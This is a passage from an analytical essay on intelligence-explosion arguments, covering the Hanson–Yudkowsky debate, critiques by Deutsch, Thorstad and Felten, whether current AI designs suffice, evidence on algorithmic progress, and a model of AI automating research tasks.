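The first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows why the speed of a feedback loop matters as well as its strength. The reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. But 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed because they came from the decay of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so its growth had to wait for them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly,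 AI progress would be far more abrupt if an AI could sustain it by rewriting its software and renting computers than if each round had to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

| Return on reinvestment | His name for it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | The easy discoveries are gone. Millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one, and few are worth building. |
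| Just above 1 | Intelligence combustion | AI takes over a growing share of mental work, and the world economy gradually speeds up. |
| Well above 1 in the fast loops | Intelligence explosion | One system improves itself until it is far abler than people, without having to wait for new factories. |

He expects the third, partly because of how he ranks the uses of a given amount of computing power. He considers more minds the least valuable use, larger or faster minds more valuable, and better-designed minds the most valuable. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones running in parallel, but slow ones cannot always replace a fast one, because some steps can't start until others finish. And no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of a human.

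The argument that speed matters more than numbers is sound for tasks with many dependent steps. The argument that design matters more than speed is less secure, because it compares humans with chimpanzees, and humans accumulate science while chimpanzees don't. There may or may not be another such gap above humans. Yudkowsky concedes that his model makes only "vague qualitative predictions". He also accepts that if the researchers sustaining Moore's law thought faster as chips improved, everyone else would probably see runaway progress. He thinks faster humans would not be superintelligent, but he doesn't deny that they could cause an explosion of their own.

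### Deep insights or accumulated knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over these questions on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Their most basic disagreement was about where progress in AI would come from. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work could let one project pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson thought ability came mostly from a large stock of knowledge and methods, which many people would build and share across an economy.

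*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account by someone who read the debate at the time, compares Hanson's picture to the industrial revolution. Gears made the steam engine possible, the steam engine made the railway possible, and different people were responsible for each stage. By this reasoning, nobody invents intelligence all at once, just as nobody invented industry that way.

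Hanson and Yudkowsky's clearest disagreement was about Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to give a computer common sense by entering large amounts of knowledge by hand. A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a post in which Hanson approved of a lesson Lenat drew from an earlier program, that "architecture is overrated". According to the post, AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood at most a few simple mathematical objects, and nothing about the real world.

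Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, today's language models do far more than Cyc without using anything from it, and Hanson had partly conceded this by 2011. But Hanson's broader claim that minds need a great deal of content has held up better. Language models became useful by absorbing an enormous amount of human writing. A general learning method extracted the knowledge, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but the writing had to contain it.

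Hanson mainly disputed the idea of a sudden takeover. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his post on the 2011 debate, he thought it quite unlikely that one team would find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to taking over the world within weeks. One reader replied that many small advances could give the same lead to the owner of the first AI researcher better than any human, if that AI had ideas 10 or 100 times as fast as the best human. How large each insight is and whether progress is concentrated in one place are therefore separate questions, although the debaters often treated them together.

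They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson preferred to extend well-measured patterns, such as the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, and distrusted theories that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky objected that people choose different patterns and get different answers. For example, Kurzweil extends Moore's law, Hanson extends economic history, and one online critic grouped the Singularity with other beliefs in a coming new world, which have never come true.

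Yudkowsky added that a trend can break when its causes change. He borrowed this point from the economist Robert Lucas, who noted that the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted once the American central bank tried to exploit it. Past growth came from people who could not redesign their own brains, so Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could use it to predict what minds without that limit would do.

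This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts based on past growth, but it doesn't provide better forecasts. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's model of an economy of brain emulations included only extra workers, not better minds. Hanson replied that a modeler can leave out a factor without thinking it negligible, since every model leaves out something important.

### The debate in the light of 2026

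Hanson expected brain emulations to transform the economy, but AI systems that learn from data arrived first. Still, events have so far been closer to his account of how progress would spread. Several large companies compete with AI systems of broadly similar ability, and none has left the rest of the world behind the way Yudkowsky feared a single project might. Progress has also depended heavily on more hardware and many small improvements, and insights did little before the hardware was available.

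But the feedback loop that Yudkowsky stressed now exists. In August 2026, Ord listed examples of AI contributing to AI research, including finding better training algorithms and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helping to write the code of new AI systems, and running experiments to improve them. The leading companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of designing and building its successor. Most of these contributions improve existing methods, so they don't confirm the idea of one decisive insight. But they concentrate progress inside a few organisations, which fits Hanson's picture of an economy-wide process less well.

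Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop cannot yet sustain its own acceleration but is getting stronger. That fits neither Yudkowsky's fizzle nor his explosion, and the gradual outcome could be either stable or an early stage of the abrupt one. Neither debater's theory predicts how long such a stage should last, so several more years of gradual progress would be only moderate evidence against Yudkowsky.

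### Whether human minds are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a higher kind of mind is possible. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. The idea resembles universality in computing, where any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If minds are similar, an AI could think faster or remember more than a person, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand.

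In Deutsch's view, the leap from apes to humans crossed the only threshold of its kind, so Yudkowsky cannot extrapolate from it. Deutsch concludes that AI would not be especially revolutionary, since "we already have billions of humans" (quoted in the collection *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*).

A reply on the same page is that a digital mind's speed, ease of copying and ability to share goals with its copies would be transformative by themselves. This reply accepts Deutsch's premise that all minds can understand the same things, but rejects his conclusion. If the premise is true, a Singularity would have to come from faster thinking and more minds, so his theory counts against the view that a Singularity requires new kinds of minds, but not against a Singularity itself.

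A defender of the new-minds view can reply that how soon a mind can understand something matters more than whether it could eventually understand it. Two programs may both be able to sort any list, but for a million items, a simple method takes about a trillion steps and a good one takes about 20 million, making it 50,000 times as fast on the same computer. For a long enough list, only the better program will finish in a human lifetime. A mind with better ways of learning could have a similar advantage over people.

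Deutsch could fairly answer that once somebody finds a better method, people can adopt it too and run it on computers. That answer works for sorting, where the method is easy to write down. It works less well if the advantage lies in recognising promising ideas, since experts often can't explain how they do that. The universality argument therefore sets no useful limit on how much more capable than people an AI could be over a decade or a century, although it may be right about what people could understand given unlimited time.

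### Thorstad's case from diminishing returns

Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human ability and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow. His objection doesn't depend on any theory of what minds can understand. Growth fast enough to make machines thousands of times as intelligent as people would be extraordinary, and he thinks the claim that it will happen needs correspondingly strong evidence. He expects bottlenecks, physical limits and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas to slow growth.

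Thorstad draws his examples of ideas getting harder to find from outside computing as well as from Moore's law. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The remaining ideas are harder to find whoever is looking, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty.

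That is a sound point, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. In Jones's equation, every advance makes the next one harder to find, and growth still speeds up if better AI adds research effort quickly enough to compensate. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, but replies that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles. Jones's equation already applies that decline at every step, so the accumulated decline counts against an explosion only if the returns to research are too low or get worse as AI improves. The published estimates of those returns are too close to the threshold to show whether they are too low.

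Thorstad is on firmer ground against Bostrom, who proposed that

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improvement

If an AI's design effort is proportional to its intelligence and the difficulty of improving it stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. To get singular growth, Bostrom assumed that improvement becomes easier as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the difficulty. He supported this with a scenario, based roughly on Moore's law and better software, in which capacity doubles every 18 months with about the same effort. But Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind chips rose steeply, so the history of chips does not show that improvement becomes easier.

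Thorstad also doubts that hardware is a good measure of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and models of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. Thorstad challenges believers in a Singularity to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

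The evaluation group METR now measures how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. Ord notes that this "time horizon" has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. But even an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI could reliably complete tasks of the tested kind, of any length. It might still learn less efficiently than a person or lack creativity. The measure therefore meets Thorstad's challenge, but it doesn't show that intelligence as a whole has grown exponentially.

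### Chess and the choice of scale

In the CITP post on chess ratings, the computer scientist Ed Felten supposes that machine design has returns as poor as those in chess, so that multiplying a machine's intelligence by some factor adds only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer. Its rate of improvement is then proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, and a machine of intelligence 1,000 would improve only three times as fast as one of intelligence 10. Over a long time *T*, intelligence would grow roughly as *T* × log(*T*), barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no explosion.

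Felten doesn't claim to know that design works like this, but he finds it very plausible based on his study of how computing power affects what programs can achieve. He concludes that Good was wrong to call an explosion unquestionable, and that people who expect one have to explain why machine design would be different. His conclusion is reasonable because Good gave no argument about the rate of return.

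Ord objects that a chess rating is itself a logarithm, so the same history can suggest either poor or good returns, depending on the scale used. This weakens the evidence but doesn't refute Felten's model, because nothing in chess determines which scale matches how useful a machine is in designing the next one.

Ord adds that changing the scale cannot create or remove singular growth, provided both measures can rise without limit. If intelligence reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Felten's process would therefore not produce singular growth on either scale. The outcome depends on how much design speeds up as designers become more capable, and measuring that requires data from AI research rather than from games.

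### How much room there is above humans

All these arguments about growth assume that much abler minds are possible. Hutter considers whether intelligence has a ceiling, using a definition he developed with Shane Legg. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They give every agent a score between 0 and 1 for its expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. One theoretical agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI, but real agents could come closer and closer to it.

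Intelligence would have a ceiling in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because a player who never made a mistake could not become more intelligent, however fast it thought. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by examining every possible game is far beyond any real computer, so players can keep improving without reaching the limit.

Further progress could still matter even if the score has a ceiling. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score rises from 0 to 1. If the score *I* is rescaled as 1 ÷ (1 − *I*), the result goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. He thinks the original scale is more natural here, which would make this "explosion" only an effect of the units. But a tiny advantage can sometimes decide who wins, as in a race, and the winner may take everything.

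Hutter doesn't know where humans stand on his scale. If they were close to the top, an AI with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensible to them. He doubts that they are, because he sees no good reason why humans should be near the top even of what biology could produce, but he can't rule it out. Chalmers also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the limit.

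The most direct evidence is how badly people do at some mental tasks. Yudkowsky points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although their brains contain an enormous number of processing elements. This shows that there was plenty of room to improve on human arithmetic, as computers have done, but it shows less about scientific judgement. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on research on human expertise to conclude more broadly that, despite real limits to prediction, AI could do substantially better than people at mental simulation and pattern recognition, and perhaps even master fields that are now too hard for humans.

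An explosion could also stop far below the ultimate limit. Ord lists several lower limits, including what silicon chips can do, what neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, and what an AI can learn from the available data. Some skills depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. A system might become extremely good at mathematics and programming and then stall in subjects where it has no reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones.

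If the ceiling on intelligence turned out to be low, Chalmers would rely on speed and numbers instead. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. That is equivalent to running the whole team about 160 million times as fast. He writes that such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as people are above mice.

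## Whether present AI designs need replacing

Chalmers called machine learning extendible because developers could train a system for longer or improve the way it learns. Many AI researchers doubt that longer training will be enough and think someone has to find a new design first. That dispute is separate from whether the Singularity needs minds more capable than human ones, because AI might need a new design just to reach the human level, or today's design might take it well beyond that level.

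### What today's systems consist of

Developers build a system such as ChatGPT or Claude in four steps:

1. They set up a transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It turns each token of text into a long list of numbers and passes these through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's numbers using those of the most relevant earlier tokens, and a further calculation then works on each token separately. The final layer gives a probability for every possible next token.
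2. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token over and over, across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the right tokens become more likely.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. This stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).
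4. They connect the trained model to software with which it can search the web, run programs and keep notes in files.

Strictly speaking, only the transformer in step 1 is architecture. Developers have changed it a good deal since 2017. Many models now use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks. This roughly halves the computing needed for a given result. People who call for a new architecture usually want a system that learns in a different way, so they are objecting to steps 2 and 3 as well. Such a system could still use a transformer.

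### Learning on the job, and from few examples

A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use the text in front of it, including notes from earlier sessions, but it doesn't gain experience as an employee does. After six months in a job, a person has a feel for the work that would be hard to write down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued since about mid-2025 that this lack of basic learning abilities makes models less useful at work, and he repeated the point in November 2026 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. A million copies of a human-level mind would also lack much of what makes a large workforce valuable if they learned nothing lasting from a day's work.

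The other common complaint is that models need far too many examples. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads Safe Superintelligence, made this case in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. That student will beat one who practised for 100 hours and did well, but the second will probably have the better career.

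Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed a more definite alternative. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because people already have a "world model", an internal model of how things behave, which they can use to predict the effects of their actions. His proposed system would have separate parts for perception, prediction, memory and choosing actions. It would learn largely from video, and would predict a simplified description of what comes next instead of every pixel. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue this programme at his own company.

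LeCun's programme shows that the word "architecture" is ambiguous. V-JEPA 2, a video model that his group at Meta released in 2025, follows his approach to prediction, but its network is a transformer. After training on more than a million hours of video, it needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to plan simple movements for a robot arm in a laboratory that was not in its training data. This is some evidence that a different way of learning can reduce the need for examples of a new task, although a million hours of video is far more than any child watches.

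Most AI researchers shared such doubts in early 2025. In a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published that March, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The survey recorded only opinions, and it is now old. The first models trained to reason at length had appeared only a few months before the survey, and respondents may have disagreed about whether such training counted as a current approach.

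### A learning algorithm still to be found

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, goes further than Sutskever or LeCun. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) says that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, as groups of people can. Byrnes expects that language models never will, whatever training or tools developers add, though he states this belief without arguing for it in the essay.

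He cites the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as evidence that a better algorithm exists. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge. The same design learns to see, speak, move and do science. The instructions for building it have to fit into the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet without further modification, it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

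Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but naturally limits them to what people already know. He contrasts them with deaf children in Nicaragua, who grew up without a grammatical language and created one. A language model trained on text that had no grammar would not invent grammar.

He expects the consequences of finding the missing algorithm to be abrupt:

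- Training a human-level system would take about a thousandth of the computing used for language models in 2022, and one gaming graphics card might be enough.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same distance.
- That step would take two years at most, and possibly only a week.

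Byrnes thought all this was probably 5 to 25 years away. His scenario starts with a new design, but much of what follows also appears in the human-thought view. His list of ways to improve on a human brain includes more speed, copying, and merging what the copies learn, as well as more neurons and whatever makes geniuses exceptional.

The cortex shows that a physical system can learn the way people do, but not that the algorithm would need little compute or that language models can't reach the same abilities by another route. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that a simple core need not be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but it took many years of research to get them this far, and the brain looks more complicated. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with language models, which would make the transition more gradual.

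Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why nobody has found the algorithm yet, even with so much money at stake. This famous conjecture about prime numbers had gone unproved since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 AI helped to prove it. The example still supports his point that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a very long time. But the proof counts against his prediction that language models would help to find the new algorithm only as ordinary research tools, much like a search engine. If AI can help to solve a problem that mathematicians could not solve for 167 years, it might also help to find a better way for machines to learn.

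### What existing designs achieved in 2026

AI passed the limits sceptics had set for it most clearly in mathematics. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4, the top tier of the FrontierMath benchmark of very hard problems, when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

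AI has also produced new results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems (Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, 2026). A committee of five experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

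In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named such results as a sign that it was time to panic. He complains that people now keep changing the test to whatever AI has not yet done.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that present designs can only repeat what people know. Companies keep the details of their best networks secret, so new architecture may explain some of the progress. But OpenAI still pretrains its models and can compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-6.2 Astra on the same measure of text prediction, so they are recognisably the same kind of system. The biggest change was in reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not any human has written them down.

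Mathematics suits that kind of training unusually well because a computer can check a proof. But mathematics hardly tests the abilities that Sutskever and Patel say are missing. A model can solve a problem in one long session without remembering anything afterwards, and success at proofs is poor evidence that it could run a company, where nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right.

Even so, the results in mathematics and other fields where answers can be checked changed Patel's forecast. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He thinks it will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He maintains his complaint about learning,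 and still thinks it naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could do all office work.

The two positions are compatible if AI research is easier to automate than most jobs. A model that can't learn on the job might still be good enough at running experiments to help find a design that can. Present designs could then start an acceleration, even if a later design had to sustain it.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel (2026) summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but for 2027 he predicted AI that could beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots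 that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both thought that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a plan either way.

### Questions that are easy for people

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for weaknesses on questions that people find easy. They collected 544 such questions, starting from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

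Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. If a model misreads a picture at the start, faster or longer thinking will mostly work from the same mistake, which limits how far speed can make up for missing ability. The test doesn't show why the models misread pictures. A transformer might be a poor design for vision, or the models might have had too little training on the right kinds of images.

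Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Unreliability matters more in some kinds of work than others. A mathematician can discard nine failed proofs and keep the tenth, but nobody would accept that failure rate from a robot surgeon. AI research is closer to mathematics, since most failed experiments waste only time and computing power.

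### New designs or many small improvements

The history of AI might show whether progress usually needs new designs. Researchers measure an improvement by how much computing it saves, so a method that reaches the same result with half the computing counts as a twofold gain. An earlier study estimated that language models gained about 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from.

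They first took a small modern transformer and swapped its components, one at a time, for older versions. Most of the newer components had each cut the computing needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the network that preceded it, but the measured gain was 7.9 times, far below 22,000.

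Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy target, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. So the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. They extended that trend to the computing budgets of 2023.

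| Change | Computing saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The middle row is a correction to the 2020 Kaplan rule, which had led developers to train models that were too large on too little text. A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data, along with many small improvements that the study did not cover, may account for part of it.

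This is the best evidence that new designs matter, because one change of architecture outweighs everything else in the table. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend more on new architectures than on refinements. But their models had at most 29 million parameters, while large commercial ones have hundreds of billions, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. One successful change of architecture is also weak evidence of how often such changes occur.

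The same evidence makes "algorithmic progress" harder to interpret. Suppose a company switches to transformers and then only buys more computers each year. Its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, but they don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the progress that people credit to clever ideas is therefore due to larger budgets.

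### Progress since the transformer

After transformers became the standard design, better data contributed more to progress than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best publicly known model design and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

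Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reached a similar breakdown by a different method, guessing how to divide up a roughly 600-fold drop in training cost. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cost about $43,000 to train, and a recent program called nanochat matches it for $73.

| Source of the gain | Byrnes's guess, GPT-2 to nanochat | Patel and Han's measurement, 2019–2025 |
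|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times | not measured |
| Better models and learning algorithms | 5 times | 3.7 times |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 times | not measured |
| Better data | 8 times | 12 times |

Byrnes chose his figures to fit a known total, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring. He thinks changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

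Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about four times a year. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use might drop from 60% to 40%, and engineers might then raise it back to 60%. That takes ingenuity, but the overall gain comes from having more chips. Byrnes admits he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it, so his explanation is a reasonable guess about figures he can't inspect.

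Savings in computing also understate how much changes in architecture have helped. Patel and Han point out that better models helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. Without changes that keep training stable and reduce the memory it needs, extra chips would have been of little use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, is an example. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 31 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek saved computing partly through a mixture of experts and a more compact form of attention, both changes to the transformer that work best at large scale.

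### The contribution of reinforcement learning

Most of these estimates leave out the change that improved recent models most. Kaplan compared models by their score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures below for OpenAI models.

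| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but was less capable than o1. The difference in capability came from large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The faster growth began roughly when companies started to concentrate on this kind of training.

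Whether that counts as a new design depends on how one defines the term. The network was still a transformer, and reinforcement learning is decades old. But someone who said in early 2024 that more pretraining would not be enough, and that the field needed another idea, was at least partly right. That idea turned out to add to the existing design rather than replace it.

Pretraining is also still producing gains. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss OpenAI measured on code from its own projects had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A falling loss could come from new architecture, better data or more computing, and we can't tell which from the curve alone. The rise in capability scores did not speed up as much, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*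 (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable anywhere. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. This seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues, who suspect that growing budgets explain much of the apparent algorithmic progress, but they studied only pretraining up to 2023. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The final training run has become a smaller share of the total.

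### Architectures designed by AI

If the field does need a new design, AI might find it, though Ord's examples of AI helping to build AI include no successor to the transformer. The clearest successes so far are modifications of existing networks. In *Primer* (2021), So and colleagues at Google used an automated search that made random changes to a transformer's program and kept the versions that learned best. With 1.9 billion parameters, the resulting model matched an ordinary transformer's performance using about a third of the computing. Two simple changes accounted for most of the gain.

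More ambitious attempts are under way. Axios reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, left with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures. But automated researchers may make faster progress on training data than on architectures. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that many past improvements in training data were ones such systems could find by trial and error. The systems could filter the text in a new way, train a small model on it and check the result.

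Architecture may be harder to improve through small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design that is much better at large scale can look only modestly better, or even worse, in a small test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as a possible argument for or against an explosion driven by software alone, depending on one's other assumptions. An AI workforce with plenty of ideas but few chips could test thousands of small networks and still discard the transformer's successor, because it couldn't do the large training run that would have shown the design's value.

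## Whether speed and numbers can replace ability in AI research

AI research consists of many jobs, such as thinking of a new design, writing the code, watching the training run and deciding which small-scale results to test at a larger scale. Current AI systems do some of these jobs far better than others. If a system can't do a job at all, ten thousand copies of it can't either, though by doing other jobs they may free people to spend more time on that one. How much the copies speed up research depends on how many jobs are left for people.

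*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, models this problem mathematically. The model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. More efficient AI lets a company run more copies or get more work out of each one, so efficiency covers both speed and numbers.

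### One leading researcher against many students

Jones's equation adds all research labour together, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, but the equation implies that some number would. The argument for a labour explosion relies on the same assumption, because it requires that enough copies of an AI could do anything.

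The example appeals to intuition. Someone could reply that a million students would include a few future Radfords, but that reply depends on the students differing from one another, unlike identical copies of an AI.

Tadepalli's model replaces the single pool of labour with a range of tasks that need one another:

- People can do every task. AI can do only a share α of them, which is its capability.
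- L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. Both people and computers are in fixed supply, so X grows only when AI becomes more efficient.
- The company divides its people and computers among the tasks in whatever way produces the most research.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution again, here between tasks. At zero, extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, so no task becomes unimportant however well the others go.

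### How much unlimited AI labour could achieve

Suppose that AI labour becomes unlimited but capability stays the same. Research output then can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This ceiling is easiest to understand when σ is zero. If AI automates half the tasks, the researchers who used to do them move to the other half. Each remaining task then gets twice as many people, so research output doubles. If AI automates 90% of the tasks, everyone works on the remaining tenth, and output rises tenfold.

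Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which comes from an Epoch AI model of automation. At this value, abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of people on the other tasks. The exponent is −1 ÷ 0.39, or about −2.56. Automating half the tasks therefore allows 2^2.56, or about 6 times as much research, and automating 90% allows 10^2.56, or about 370 times as much.

The next table applies Tadepalli's full formula, with σ at 0.61, to limited amounts of AI labour. Human researchers working alone would produce 1.

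| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
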